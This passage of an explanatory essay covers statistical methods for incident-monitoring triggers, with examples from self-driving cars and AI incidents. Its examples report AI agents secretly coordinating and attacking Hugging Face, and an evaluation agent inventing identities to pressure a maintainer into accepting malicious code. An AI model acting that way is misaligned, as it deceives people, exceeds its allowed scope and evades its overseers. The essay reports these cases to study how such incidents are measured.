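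where a smaller *r* means more clustering. In a Poisson distribution the variance equals the mean, so it would be four for the firm. Suppose instead that the variance is 12, which makes *r* equal to 2. This is what the firm would see if it had slightly more than two bursts a quarter, with an average of 1.8 incidents in each. The probability of exactly *k* incidents is then

P(*k*) = (*k* + 1) · (1/3)² · (2/3)^*k*

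The average is still four incidents a quarter, so the system is within tolerance. But nine or more incidents now occur in 10 per cent of quarters instead of 2.1 per cent, so the firm's trigger produces about five times as many false alarms. To get the false alarm rate back below 5 per cent, the firm has to raise the trigger to twelve, since eleven still gives 5.4 per cent. The higher trigger roughly halves the test's power. If bursts become twice as common, the test detects the change in 21 per cent of quarters, whereas the Poisson version detected a doubling in 41 per cent.

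Abraham and colleagues used a negative binomial model for their deepfake counts. The right variance is hard to find, because the firm would need many quarters of data to estimate it. If those quarters include a real deterioration, the estimate will be too large and the trigger too high. Jones and Spiegelhalter, in *The Identification of "Unusual" Health-Care Providers From a Hierarchical Model*, discuss a related problem in comparing hospitals. Analysts commonly allow hospitals' underlying rates to differ somewhat, because no adjustment for differences between patients is perfect. Once they accept such differences as normal, it is no longer obvious which hospitals are unusual. The firm likewise has to decide how much clustering it considers normal, and if it allows a lot, it will miss real problems.

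Record-keeping can create bursts too. The AI Incident Database, a public catalogue run by human editors, added 148 incidents between May and July 2026, at least 15 of them about Kosovo. Atherton (2026), in *AI Incident Roundup*, explains that reports of manipulated media around the country's election prompted a search through older local coverage. The cluster partly reflects what an editor chose to research, but a Poisson test would treat its incidents as independent events.

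### What counts as one event

Instead of changing the model, the firm could count each burst as one event. It would need a rule for where one event ends and the next begins, and recent AI incidents show how much the count depends on that rule. In July 2026, OpenAI was running tens of thousands of AI agents (systems that carry out long tasks on their own) on a difficult cybersecurity test. Each was supposed to work alone. According to Axios' *The 5 craziest discoveries from OpenAI's HuggingFace investigation* (2026), about 1,200 of them found one another on a secret message board, and roughly 700 joined an attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data.

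That could count as one event or 700. AI Incident Database's *Incident 1604* (2026) treats the break-in as a single incident with 12 reports attached. The OECD's monitor, which collects news reports automatically, has at least six entries about the same affair. They run from OECD's *OpenAI AI Models Escape Containment and Hack Hugging Face* (2026), dated 21 July, to OECD's *OpenAI AI Agents Autonomously Coordinate and Execute Cyberattacks on Hugging Face* (2026), dated 6 August. An entry between those dates, OECD's *OpenAI Rogue AI Agent Hacks Hugging Face and Modal Labs Customer* (2026), adds a second victim.

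If four events a quarter were tolerable, a count of one would be ordinary, a count of six would have a p-value of 21 per cent, and a count of 700 would have a p-value near zero. The test assumes independent events, so the attack is better counted as one. The agents coordinated through a shared message board, so their actions were not 700 separate pieces of evidence about how often such attacks begin. But a count of one ignores the size of the attack. Gomez and colleagues found a similar weakness in existing rules for AI incidents, which assess each incident individually and so miss harm that accumulates across many. The firm can avoid both errors by counting actions with a shared cause as one episode in the rate test, and by recording the size of each episode separately and setting a limit on it.

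*Whose Risks Count?* (Allmendinger, Bogucka and colleagues, 2026) adopts the first half of this rule. It counts each harmful event or continuing episode, along with any later lawsuits and investigations, as one incident, and merges duplicate records from three public databases. Even a clear rule leaves room for judgement. The AI Incident Database gives separate numbers to breaches that Anthropic's models committed during security evaluations. That is defensible if the breaches were separate episodes, but a simple tally would show more incidents for Anthropic's evaluations than for OpenAI's, even though OpenAI's single incident involved about 700 agents.

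A failure that repeats over months is harder to count. Paeth, Atherton and colleagues (2024), in *Lessons for Editors of AI Incidents from the AI Incident Database*, use the example of the Dutch childcare benefits scandal, in which the authorities wrongly accused families of fraud, partly because of a discriminatory algorithm. Editors could record the scandal as one incident or as one for each family. *Indexing AI Risks with Incidents, Issues, and Variants* (2022) proposed that when a system repeats the same failure, editors file the later cases as "variants" of the first, which saves them a lot of work. But if an analyst counts only the main incidents, a failure that harms a thousand people in the same way adds one to the count, so a rate trigger has to count variants as well.

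Mengesha and colleagues show how widely counts of the same kind of harm can differ. For their question about chatbots and self-harm, they found 12 matching entries for 2025 in the AI Incident Database. These entries represented between 10,014 and 110,025 harmful events, almost all from two entries that described patterns across many users. The OECD's monitor had 77 matching entries for the same year, but only three individual cases remained after the researchers removed duplicates and general stories.

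### Testing many indicators

Most organisations watch for more than one kind of harm. Suppose the firm monitors twenty independent indicators, each with a tolerated rate of four a quarter and a trigger of nine. If all twenty are within tolerance, the chance that none fires is 0.979 to the power of twenty, or 65 per cent, so the firm has a 35 per cent chance of at least one false alarm each quarter. Allmendinger and colleagues sort AI incidents into 24 types of risk, and a regulator that tested that many indicators in this way would have a 40 per cent chance. Real indicators often share causes, so the chance of at least one false alarm is somewhat smaller, but false alarms tend to come several at a time.

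The Bonferroni correction divides the significance level by the number of tests. With twenty indicators, each needs a p-value of at most 5/20 = 0.25 per cent to trigger escalation. At the tolerated rate, the probability of eleven or more incidents is 0.28 per cent, so the trigger rises to twelve. False alarms almost disappear, but if one indicator's true rate doubles to eight incidents a quarter, the test detects it only 11 per cent of the time.

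A less severe alternative is to control the false discovery rate, which is the average share of alarms that are false. The usual method is the Benjamini-Hochberg procedure, in which the analyst ranks the twenty p-values from smallest to largest. The limit is 0.25 per cent for the smallest, 0.5 per cent for the second smallest, 0.75 per cent for the third, and so on up to 5 per cent. The analyst finds the last p-value in the ranking that is within its limit, then raises an alarm for that indicator and every one ranked before it. If only one indicator had eleven incidents, it would not normally raise an alarm, but if two did, both would.

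The table compares these rules with a single test of the total across all twenty indicators, for which the tolerated count is 80.

| Rule | Count needed | Chance of any false alarm when all 20 are tolerable | Chance of detecting a doubled indicator if it is the only one | Same chance if ten have doubled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No correction | 9 | 35% | 41% | 41% |
| Bonferroni | 12 | 2% | 11% | 11% |
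| False discovery rate of 5% | 12, or 9 to 11 if enough others are high | 2% | 12% | 23% |
| One test of the total | 96 overall | Under 5% | 11% | 99%, without showing which |

*False discovery rate control is a recommended alternative to Bonferroni-type adjustments* argues for using false discovery rate control in health studies, partly because Bonferroni-type corrections don't distinguish exploratory tests from tests of a hypothesis stated in advance. For a safety trigger, the advantage depends on how many indicators have worsened. When ten have doubled, false discovery rate control detects each of them about twice as often as Bonferroni does, though it still misses 77 per cent. When only one has doubled, the two methods miss it 88 and 89 per cent of the time. The test of the total detects a general deterioration very well but an isolated one poorly, so it makes sense to run it alongside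 the individual tests.

When the problem is isolated, using fewer indicators helps more than using a more sophisticated correction. With five indicators instead of twenty, the Bonferroni trigger is ten, and it detects a doubling in 28 per cent of quarters. *Statistical methods for healthcare regulation* (2011), on the methods of a regulator that rated hospital trusts, suggests that collecting fewer items of better quality may be more efficient than using the mass of routine data. With fewer indicators, however, the firm will leave some harms unwatched.

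### When the baseline is itself a count

The firm derived its tolerated rate from the board's limit. Many organisations would instead take it from experience, say by treating last quarter's four incidents as normal. But a count of four is compatible with any true rate from about 1.1 to 10.2 (the 95 per cent confidence interval). If the normal rate is really six a quarter, 15 per cent of quarters will have nine or more incidents even though nothing has changed.

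*Breaking hypothesis testing for failure rates* (2020) describes a test that allows for this. If the rate is the same in both periods, each incident is as likely to fall in one unit of time as in another. Given the total number of incidents, the count in the current period then follows a binomial distribution, like the number of heads in a series of coin tosses, with

*p* = *t*₁ / (*t*₁ + *t*₀)

where *t*₁ is the length of the current period and *t*₀ the length of the baseline. With four incidents last quarter and nine this quarter, the analyst calculates the chance of at least nine heads in 13 tosses of a fair coin. It is 13 per cent, far from the 2.1 per cent that the firm would get by treating four as a known rate, and the trigger would have to rise to twelve. A longer baseline removes most of the problem. If the firm recorded 16 incidents over the previous four quarters, nine in the current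 quarter give a p-value of 4.7 per cent and the trigger can stay at nine.

In the OECD data on chatbots and self-harm, the result of the same test depends heavily on how an event is defined. The raw entries that Mengesha and colleagues found rose from eight in 2024 to 77 in 2025, which gives a p-value far below one in a trillion. The individual cases rose from one to three, which gives a p-value of 31 per cent. Mengesha and colleagues also estimated that relevant conversations tripled over the same period. Adjusting for this increase in exposure raises the p-value for the individual cases to 74 per cent.

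Baselines also go out of date. *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* (2026) recommends recalibrating monitoring thresholds on a regular schedule and after major changes to a system. Each major change leaves the firm with a short new baseline, so its test is weak when the system is least familiar. Routine recalibration can also build a missed increase into the baseline. If the true rate doubles to eight, there is a 12 per cent chance that four quarterly tests in a row will miss it. The counts in such a year would average about six a quarter, because each was eight or lower. If the firm then adopts six as its new normal, its trigger rises to eleven, and its chance of detecting the doubled rate in any quarter falls from 41 per cent to 18. The firm can update its expected count as often as it likes, but it should change the tolerated rate only when the board changes its limit or the firm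 has better evidence about the links between incidents and deaths.

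## Who must prove what, and what each error costs

Every test so far has put the burden of proof on whoever suspects danger, because it assumes the system is within its limit unless the event count would be improbable under that assumption. A regulator could instead assume that the system exceeds its limit until the record shows otherwise, which puts the burden on whoever wants to keep the system running. The two approaches agree when there is plenty of data, but severe harms produce few events, and then the choice of approach often affects the result more than the count does.

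### Opposite tests of the same count

Both tests use confidence bounds. The lower bound is the lowest true rate at which a count as high as the observed one, or higher, would have a 5 per cent chance of occurring. The upper bound is the highest true rate at which a count as low as the observed one, or lower, would have that chance. A regulator who escalates only when danger is shown acts when the lower bound is above the tolerated rate, while one who escalates unless safety is shown acts when the upper bound is above it. A middle option is to compare the tolerated rate with the observed rate, which is the best estimate of the true rate.

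When danger has to be shown, the 5 per cent level caps the chance of a false alarm. When safety has to be shown, it caps the chance that the trigger does not fire even though the true rate is at or above the limit. For the firm, which tolerates four incidents a quarter, the rules are as follows.

| Rule | Escalate at | Chance of escalating if the true rate is 2 | If it is 4 | If it is 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
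| Only if danger is shown | 9 or more | 0.02% | 2% | 41% |
| If the best estimate is above the limit | 5 or more | 5% | 37% | 90% |
| Unless safety is shown | 1 or more | 86% | 98% | Over 99.9% |

If safety has to be shown from one quarter's data, only a quarter with no incidents passes. A system with incidents at half the tolerated rate would still trigger escalation in 86 per cent of quarters. With a full year's data, up to nine incidents would pass, but the same system would still trigger escalation in 28 per cent of years.

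One argument for requiring proof of danger is that escalation can also do harm. Kalra and Paddock describe both errors in *Driving to Safety*, a RAND Corporation report on self-driving cars. If the data wrongly suggest that the cars are safer than human drivers, people die in them. Wrongly finding them no safer delays the technology, and people die in crashes it would have prevented. Another argument is that proof of safety may be impossible to get when events are rare, so requiring it could turn a limit that looks moderate into a ban that nobody openly decided on.

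The best argument for requiring developers to prove safety is that requiring regulators to prove danger rewards developers for recording less. The less a developer records, the wider the interval around its estimate and the less likely it is that anyone can show danger. US rules oblige companies to report crashes of automated vehicles but not the miles driven. *Waymo’s driverless cars crash less often than people* (Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, 2026) found 50 crashes involving Cruise vehicles and 10 involving Zoox vehicles between 2021 and 2024 that a person would probably have reported to the police. Only Waymo, which runs driverless taxis in several US cities, published its mileage, so the researchers could not calculate a crash rate for the other two. A regulator cannot show danger from crash counts without mileage, but requiring the company to show safety would give it a reason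 to publish the mileage.

Raman, Madkour and colleagues (2025) take this position for AI in *Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence*. They recommend margins of safety wide enough to cover the uncertainty in risk estimates, an "affirmative safety approach", and erring towards safety when data are limited.

Comparing the best estimate with the limit favours neither party, but it ignores how much data lies behind the estimate. It comes close to using bounds at 50 per cent confidence, which Kalra and Paddock say car makers sometimes accept for components. In the IIHS study, Waymo's crash rate was 68 per cent below that of human drivers overall but 4 per cent above it in Austin, where the sample was small. A trigger based on the best estimate would have fired in Austin. In Waymo's figures to June 2026, its injury crash rate there was 84 per cent below the human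 rate. Those figures use a different measure and come from the company itself, but they suggest that the 4 per cent result was weak evidence of a higher crash rate.

### Ten runs out of 122

A recent AI incident falls between the two tests. In July 2026 the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) was testing how well seven AI models could break into a simulated computer network. It had deliberately given them internet access and switched off the developers' filters against misuse. According to AISI's *Incident Report* (2026), agents took 19 unsanctioned actions against real people or organisations, across 10 of the 122 runs. In the worst case, an agent tried to insert malicious code into a public software project and invented several identities to press a maintainer to approve it, but the maintainer refused.

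Suppose that AISI had set a limit beforehand, and had said that it would tolerate such behaviour in at most 5 per cent of runs. (It had set no such limit.) The best estimate is 10/122, or 8.2 per cent. The exact 95 per cent interval comes from the binomial distribution, by solving two equations for the true rate *p*:

P(10 or more of 122, given *p*) = 0.025, which gives *p* = 4.0%

P(10 or fewer of 122, given *p*) = 0.025, which gives *p* = 14.6%

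The tests described above put the whole 5 per cent error probability on one side, so their bounds are slightly closer together, at 4.5 and 13.5 per cent. Either way, the 5 per cent limit lies inside the interval. If the true rate were at that limit, ten or more such runs would occur with probability 0.086, so the result does not show danger and the first test does not trigger escalation. The second test does, because the result does not show safety either. The middle option also triggers escalation, because the best estimate is above the limit.

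In 122 runs, at least eleven must be bad to show that the risk is above this limit, and at most one can be bad to show that it is below. Two to ten bad runs are not enough to show either, so the decision to escalate depends on which side was given the burden of proof.

These figures treat the runs as independent, but some were not. AISI reports that one agent left public messages offering to collaborate, along with accounts that later agents found and used. Most of the 19 actions belonged to one sustained line of activity. If every two runs carried only as much information as one independent run, the evidence would be equivalent to 5 in 61 independent runs, with an interval from 2.7 to 18.1 per cent and a p-value of 0.19. Dependence between runs therefore makes both danger and safety harder to show.

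More importantly, pooling the models hides that nine of the ten bad runs came from Anthropic's Mythos 5. Those nine runs contained 17 of the actions, and the other two actions came from a single run of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. Mythos 5 had 43 runs in total, so its rate was 21 per cent, which gives a p-value of about 0.0002 against the 5 per cent limit. That p-value overstates the evidence, because Mythos 5 was singled out after the results were known and the runs were not independent. Even so, a separate limit for each model would very probably have led to a different verdict on Mythos 5 from the pooled one.

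The 8.2 per cent figure also applies only to this test. In some runs, a faulty prompt led the agent to treat the task as unsolvable unless it went beyond its intended scope. AISI says it cannot yet estimate how likely such behaviour is elsewhere.

### When nothing has happened

The other five models took no unsanctioned action in their 44 runs. It is tempting to call them safe, but a clean record has an upper bound too. If the true rate is *p* and the runs are independent, the probability of no events in *n* runs is (1 − *p*)^*n*. The upper bound is the value of *p* that makes this 5 per cent:

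(1 − *p*)^*n* = 0.05, so *n* · ln(1 − *p*) = ln 0.05 ≈ −3

For small *p*, ln(1 − *p*) is approximately −*p*, so *p* ≈ 3/*n*, which statisticians call the rule of three. For 44 clean runs it gives 6.8 per cent (the exact figure is 6.6), so even a perfect record over 44 runs would not show that these models meet a 5 per cent limit. Showing that they meet it would take 59 clean runs, and a limit of one in a thousand would take about 3,000.

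Kalra and Paddock apply the same formula to driving. In 2013 the United States had 1.09 traffic deaths per 100 million miles driven. Dividing three by that rate gives 275 million miles. Autonomous vehicles would have to drive that far without a death to show, with 95 per cent confidence, that their fatality rate is no higher. A fleet of 100 cars driving day and night at an average of 25 miles per hour would need 12.5 years.

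That is the easiest case, because it assumes the cars cause no deaths. If they instead cause 20 per cent fewer deaths than human drivers, Kalra and Paddock calculate that they would need to drive about 5 billion miles for an even chance of demonstrating the improvement, and more than 11 billion for an 80 per cent chance. For a 5 per cent improvement the figure is 215 billion. They mention a less demanding alternative, a non-inferiority test, which only requires showing that the cars are no more than some small amount worse than human drivers.

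By the end of June 2026, Waymo's cars had driven 271.3 million miles without a human driver, roughly the distance in the first calculation. But the zero-death case no longer applies. Westword's *Self-driving Waymo involved in crash in Denver, police say not at fault* (2026) counts three fatal collisions involving Waymo vehicles. In two, a human driver hit an empty Waymo from behind. In the third, a car driven by a human reportedly struck a pedestrian, who was thrown against a Waymo.

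At the 2013 national rate, 271.3 million miles of human driving would lead to about three deaths. If all three collisions fell within those miles and each killed one person, the bounds on Waymo's rate are 0.3 and 2.9 deaths per 100 million miles, or about a quarter of the human rate and more than two and a half times it. Neither a regulator who has to show danger nor a company that has to show safety could do so with this record. With three deaths, the company would need about 710 million miles to show safety. The comparison is rough because the national figure covers every kind of road, while Waymo drives mostly on city streets. Waymo says it has not driven enough miles for a significant result on deaths.

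Nobody considered Waymo at fault in these collisions, and excluding them lowers the upper bound to 1.1, almost exactly the human rate. But the human rate includes deaths in crashes where the driver was not to blame, so excluding only Waymo's would bias the comparison in its favor. The bias could be large. Understanding AI's *Human drivers keep crashing into Waymos* (2026) reviewed 78 Waymo crashes that caused an injury or set off an airbag, and in 48 of them another vehicle had hit the Waymo from behind.

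Waymo has already driven enough miles to test its safety on serious injuries. It reports 95 per cent fewer crashes with a serious injury or death than human drivers would have had in the same areas. Its figures imply about three such crashes, against an expected 58. The upper bound on a count of three is 7.8, so Waymo easily passes even the test that requires proof of safety. These are the company's own comparisons, although they use public crash reports and the IIHS study is consistent with them. They also pool many versions of the software, and Waymo acknowledges that dividing the miles between versions would reduce statistical power. A good record over 271 million miles is therefore weaker evidence about a newly released version.

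### Putting a price on each error

Neither a fixed burden of proof nor a 5 per cent convention takes account of what the errors cost. Decision theory does so directly. Let *q* be the probability, given everything known, that the true rate is above the tolerated rate. Escalating when the rate is tolerable costs C_false, and failing to escalate when it is excessive costs C_miss. Escalating then has an expected cost of (1 − *q*) · C_false, and not escalating has an expected cost of *q* · C_miss. Escalation is the cheaper choice when

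*q* · C_miss > (1 − *q*) · C_false

which rearranges to

*q* > C_false / (C_false + C_miss)

If the firm thinks that missing a dangerous quarter is 50 times as bad as an unnecessary investigation, it should investigate as soon as *q* exceeds 1/51, about 2 per cent. If the two errors are equally bad, the cutoff is 50 per cent. Waiting until *q* reaches 95 per cent makes sense only if an unnecessary escalation is 19 times as bad as a missed danger. That could be true of withdrawing a vaccine during an epidemic, but it is unlikely to be true of asking an engineer to read logs.

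The firm cannot get *q* from a p-value, because *q* also depends on what the firm believed before it saw the count. Statisticians call this belief a prior, and Bayes' theorem combines it with the data. For a Poisson rate λ, the convenient prior is a gamma distribution. Gamma(4, 1) has a mean of four and a density proportional to λ³ · e^(−λ). It carries about as much information as one earlier quarter with four incidents. Under this prior, the probability that the rate is above four is 0.43 before the quarter begins.

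Now suppose that the firm records eight incidents. The Poisson formula gives each rate a weight proportional to λ⁸ · e^(−λ), and multiplying the two yields

λ³ · e^(−λ) × λ⁸ · e^(−λ) = λ¹¹ · e^(−2λ)

This is a Gamma(12, 2) distribution, with a mean of six. The probability that the true rate is above four has risen to 0.89. The 5 per cent test would not have triggered escalation, because it needs nine incidents.

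The next table applies the expected-loss rule to this prior and to a single quarter's count.

| Unnecessary escalation compared with missed danger | Escalate when *q* exceeds | Lowest count that triggers escalation |
|---|---|---|
| One-fiftieth as bad | 2% | 0 |
| One-tenth as bad | 9% | 1 |
| Equally bad | 50% | 5 |
| Ten times as bad | 91% | 9 |

The last three rows reproduce the three triggers from the start of the section. With this prior, a firm that requires proof of safety acts as if a miss were ten times as bad as a false alarm, and one that requires proof of danger acts as if a false alarm were ten times as bad as a miss, whether or not anyone at the firm believes it. The exact ratios depend on the prior, but a burden of proof always implies some view of how bad the two errors are relative to each other.

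In the first row, where the ratio is 1 to 50, the firm would escalate even after a quarter with no incidents, because *q* would still be 4 per cent. The firm would need two clean quarters to bring *q* below the cutoff. Someone who starts out believing that a system is 43 per cent likely to be too dangerous, and that a miss is 50 times as bad as a false alarm, should already be investigating.

### How much the prior contributes

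The 0.89 depends on the firm's starting odds as well as the eight incidents. The firm started with odds of 0.77 to 1 that the rate was excessive and ended at 7.9 to 1, so the count multiplied the odds by about ten. If the firm had given the rates above four a lower total probability at the start, while keeping the same relative weights among them and among the rates below four, the multiplier would have been the same but the final probability could have been much lower.

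| Probability of an excessive rate beforehand | After eight incidents |
|---|---|
| 43% | 89% |
| 10% | 54% |
| 1% | 9% |

Whether this matters depends on how bad a miss is compared with a false alarm. If a miss is 50 times as bad, the firm should escalate in all three cases, and would hold back only if its prior probability had been below about 0.2 per cent. If a false alarm is ten times as bad as a miss, the firm should not escalate in any of them. When the two errors are closer to equally bad, the decision depends on the prior, so the firm that started at 10 per cent escalates and the one that started at 1 per cent does not. More data reduces the prior's influence. The Gamma(4, 1) prior carries as much weight as one quarter's records, so it makes up half of the evidence after the first quarter and a fifth after the fourth.

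### Convenient numbers and tired responders

One objection to this approach is that a firm can choose its costs and its prior to get the answer it wants. A company that doesn't want to suspend a profitable product can assign a high cost to suspension, assume a 1 per cent prior probability of a problem, and present the result as an objective calculation. A significance test at the 5 per cent level leaves the company less room to adjust the result.

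A significance test leaves less room for judgement than the expected-loss rule, but it still depends on a judgement about how bad each error is. With the firm's prior, a trigger of nine incidents makes sense only if an unnecessary escalation is between about 8 and 15 times as bad as a missed danger. A board would probably not approve that ratio for an investigation if it saw it in writing, and the expected-loss rule requires someone to write it down. Others can then dispute the ratio and check whether the decision stays the same when the numbers change, as it does with eight incidents and a ratio of 1 to 50.

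A firm that discloses its numbers can still revise them after seeing the count, so the costs, the prior and the resulting trigger have to be set before the quarter starts, preferably by someone who isn't responsible for the product's revenue. Any revision should apply only to later quarters. For the firm's customers and regulator, the published rule is then a single whole number, which is no harder to check than a significance test.

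A prior fixed in advance can go out of date. AISI had judged open internet access an acceptable risk for earlier generations of models, and it says it did not revisit that judgement quickly enough as models became more capable. A rule fixed in advance should therefore also specify which events reopen it, such as a new model, and require starting again from a wide prior when one occurs instead of carrying over the old model's good record.

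The other objection is that a low cutoff produces many alarms, and responders who keep finding nothing wrong are likely to check less carefully, a problem known as alarm fatigue. Suppose the firm's true rate is eight in one quarter out of ten and four in the rest. If it escalates only when danger is shown, about a third of its alarms are false. That share rises to 79 per cent if it uses the best estimate, and to 90 per cent if it escalates unless safety is shown. The extra alarms may then add little protection. The best-estimate rule raises an alarm in 90 per cent of the bad quarters, but if responders take only half of its alarms seriously, it leads to effective action in 45 per cent of them. The strictest trigger achieves 41 per cent if responders take all of its alarms seriously.

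Counting alarm fatigue in C_false partly answers this objection. An unnecessary investigation takes up staff hours and reduces the attention responders give the next alarm. A firm that counts only the hours will set its cutoff too low. It would have to learn from its own responders how large the loss of attention is.

The better reply is to set a separate cutoff for each response. C_false is small for a look at the logs and very large for a suspension, so the same rule gives a low cutoff for the first and a high one for the second. AISI's response roughly fit this pattern. When its security monitoring flagged unusual traffic that could have had an innocent explanation, the team began reviewing the agent's activity within minutes. AISI declared an incident and stopped the related evaluations only after finding the malicious code. The review needed very little evidence because very little would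 have been lost if the traffic had been harmless. By the same reasoning, a regulator can ask a company to prove safety to avoid an inquiry, and still accept the burden of proving danger before it orders a shutdown.

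## Testing repeatedly as reports arrive

A firm that tests this quarter's count will test next quarter's as well, and every test brings another chance of a false alarm. If the true rate stays at four incidents a quarter, a trigger of nine fires in 2.1 per cent of quarters. The chance that it fires at least once in a year is

1 − (1 − 0.021)⁴ = 8%

and over three years it is about 23 per cent. That is about one false alarm every twelve years, or nearly two a year for a firm with twenty such indicators.

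Medical researchers face a variant of the problem because they usually test all the data collected so far, so each look shares most of its data with the one before. In *Repeated Significance Tests on Accumulating Data* (1969), Armitage, McPherson and Rowe calculated that, with normally distributed data, a 5 per cent level and no real effect, the chance of a significant result within the first 50 tests is about 32 per cent. James Lind Library's *Long overdue recognition of Klim McPherson’s 1974 article on sequential analysis* describes a later calculation by McPherson, in which ten looks raise the false alarm rate from 5 per cent to nearly 20. Ten tests of separate data would raise it to 40 per cent. Overlap slows the increase but never stops it, and an analyst who keeps testing indefinitely is certain to find a significant result eventually. McPherson also calculated that testing at 1.07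 per cent each time would correct for the increase in his example.

### Wald's test for four against eight

Wald's sequential probability ratio test starts from two named rates, here the tolerated four and the feared eight. After each quarter the analyst asks how much more probable the count would be at eight than at four. For *k* incidents the ratio is

(8^*k* · e^(−8) / *k*!) / (4^*k* · e^(−4) / *k*!) = 2^*k* · e^(−4)

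Ratios from successive quarters multiply, so it is easier to add their logarithms. Each quarter the analyst adds

*k* · ln 2 − 4

to a running score that starts at zero. Six or more incidents raise the score and five or fewer lower it.

The firm then chooses its error rates, say 5 per cent for false alarms and 20 per cent for false negatives. Wald's upper boundary is ln(0.80/0.05) = 2.77, and his lower boundary is ln(0.20/0.95) = −1.56. The firm escalates if the score reaches the upper boundary, accepts that the rate is tolerable if it reaches the lower boundary, and otherwise waits for another quarter. Suppose the quarterly counts are seven, eight and seven. The score is 0.85 after the first quarter, 2.40 after the second and 3.25 after the third, so the firm escalates after the third quarter, although no quarterly count reached nine.

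The boundaries work however many looks the firm takes. Every record that ends in an alarm is at least 16 times as probable at a rate of eight as at a rate of four. At eight, such records have a total probability of about 0.80, so at four their total is at most 0.80/16, or 5 per cent. (E-processes, a newer tool for continuous monitoring, rest on a similar argument.)

Wald's approximate formulas for the average length of the test divide the average final score by the average change per quarter, which is −1.23 at a rate of four and +1.55 at a rate of eight. They give 1.1 and 1.2 quarters respectively. These figures are too low here because the formulas assume that the score stops exactly on a boundary, whereas a whole quarter's incidents can carry it well past. An exact calculation gives averages of about 2 quarters at a rate of four and 2.5 at a rate of eight. The extra time reduces the error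 rates to about 2 per cent for false alarms and 10 per cent for false negatives. A single test with errors that small would need a full year's count.

Much of the saving comes from stopping at the lower boundary, which a surveillance system can't do. If there are three or fewer incidents in the first quarter, which happens 43 per cent of the time at a rate of four, the test ends and the firm stops monitoring. A factory inspector is finished with a batch once it passes, but the firm's system stays in use and may get worse next month. Continuing the test past the lower boundary would make it slow to detect a later rise. After two years at the tolerated rate, the score would average about −9.8, and if the rate then doubled, the score would take roughly another two years to climb to 2.77. The CUSUM chart avoids this delay by keeping the score at or above zero.

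The test also depends on the feared rate. Davis describes how the Vaccine Safety Datalink tested a new combination vaccine once against a 20 per cent increase in risk and once against a doubling. The two tests gave opposite results on the same data. The firm could get the same kind of contradiction. If its true rate were 4.8, the score for testing four against eight would fall towards acceptance by an average of 0.67 a quarter, but the score for testing four against 4.8 would rise very slowly towards an alarm, by an average of 0.08 a quarter. Each test correctly favours whichever of its two rates fits better, but a regulator wants to know whether the rate is above four at all.

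### Spending a fixed budget of false alarms

Clinical trials mostly rely instead on a data monitoring committee, usually independent of the people running the trial, which meets a few times to examine the results so far and advise whether to continue. *Sequential methods and trial protocols* links the spread of group sequential tests, which analyse the data after each successive group of patients, to the extensive use of these committees. A committee can weigh evidence that the test leaves out, such as an unexpected side effect, so it normally treats a crossed stopping boundary as strong advice rather than a binding rule. The boundary still helps keep the committee from acting on every promising or alarming interim result.

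The statistician Stuart Pocock proposed using the same stricter significance level at every look. Peter O'Brien and Thomas Fleming proposed a boundary that starts extremely strict and relaxes towards the end. The table applies both methods to the firm's running total, with four quarterly looks and an overall false alarm rate of at most 5 per cent. The third column gives the trigger if the firm tested only on that date.

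| Time since start | Tolerated total | One test only | Pocock | O'Brien-Fleming |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 months | 4 | 9 | 10 | 14 |
| 6 months | 8 | 14 | 15 | 17 |
| 9 months | 12 | 19 | 21 | 20 |
| 12 months | 16 | 24 | 26 | 24 |

With the O'Brien-Fleming boundary, the final trigger is the same as for a single test at the end of the year, so adding early looks barely weakens the final test. But those looks are less likely to catch an increase than they are with the Pocock boundary. If the rate has doubled from the start, the O'Brien-Fleming boundary detects it within six months 43 per cent of the time, compared with 65 per cent for Pocock. There is good reason to prefer O'Brien-Fleming in a trial, since a few early results can mislead and stopping ends the experiment. Early alarms are more valuable for a safety trigger, so the Pocock boundary is probably the better starting point.

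Both boundaries originally required the analyst to fix the number of looks in advance. Gordon Lan and David DeMets removed this requirement with alpha spending, named after the usual symbol for the significance level. The analyst decides beforehand how much of the 5 per cent significance level can be used by the time a given share of the data has arrived. If a meeting moves from June to August, more data will have arrived, so more of the 5 per cent is available and the analyst recalculates the trigger. The spending rule itself has to stay fixed, because an analyst who could use more of the 5 per cent early after seeing a high count would be back to unadjusted testing. *Robust Alpha Spending for Unstable Data* also points to the need for data to stay unchanged once tested, a condition that incident records often fail to meet.

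After Rotashield, investigators testing a later rotavirus vaccine needed to notice any excess of bowel obstruction quickly and to show regulators that the vaccine was acceptably safe. According to *Evaluating the safety of a rotavirus vaccine*, they used a continuous boundary for the first purpose and a group sequential design for the second. The first 60,000 children did not provide enough evidence to meet the stopping criteria, so the investigators enrolled another 10,000.

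### The maximised test

Martin Kulldorff developed a version of Wald's test for the Vaccine Safety Datalink that does not need a feared rate. The maximised sequential probability ratio test, or MaxSPRT, compares the tolerated rate with whichever higher rate fits the data best, and that is simply the observed one. Kulldorff and Silva (2015), in *Continuous Post-Market Sequential Safety Surveillance with Minimum Events to Signal*, give the statistic for *c* observed events when μ were expected:

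LLR = (μ − *c*) + *c* · ln(*c*/μ)

LLR stands for log-likelihood ratio, which the analyst sets to zero whenever *c* is below μ. The test signals when the LLR reaches a critical value. There is no lower boundary, so without a signal, surveillance continues until the expected number of events reaches an upper limit, *T*, set at the start. The critical value depends on *T* because longer surveillance allows more opportunities for a false signal.

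Suppose the firm sets *T* at 20, which corresponds to five quarters at the tolerated rate. Kulldorff and Silva's tables give a critical value of 3.63 for an overall false alarm rate of 5 per cent. With no minimum number of events, a single incident in the first five hours would trigger a signal, because the expected number by then is about 0.01. Few people would want to act on one incident, so Kulldorff and Silva also examine a rule that requires a minimum number of events before a signal, and they suggest four. Because this rule prevents some early false alarms, the critical value can drop to 3.18 with the same overall false alarm rate. The test would then signal if the running total reached four incidents in the first 18 days, 11 in the first quarter, 17 by six months or 28 by the end of a year.

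Their tables also allow a comparison with the plain quarterly trigger of nine. Both rows assume five quarters of surveillance, with any doubling present from the start.

| Rule | Chance of any false alarm | Chance of detecting a doubling | Average time to detect it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nine or more in any quarter | 10% | 93% | 6.2 months |
| Maximised test, checked at every incident, minimum of three events | 5% | 94% | 5.0 months |

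The maximised test halves the false alarms and is about five weeks faster, with the same power, although the published power figures cover minimums of three and six events but not four. Raising the minimum from one event to three shortens the average time to detect a doubling by only about a week, an improvement Kulldorff and Silva call modest.

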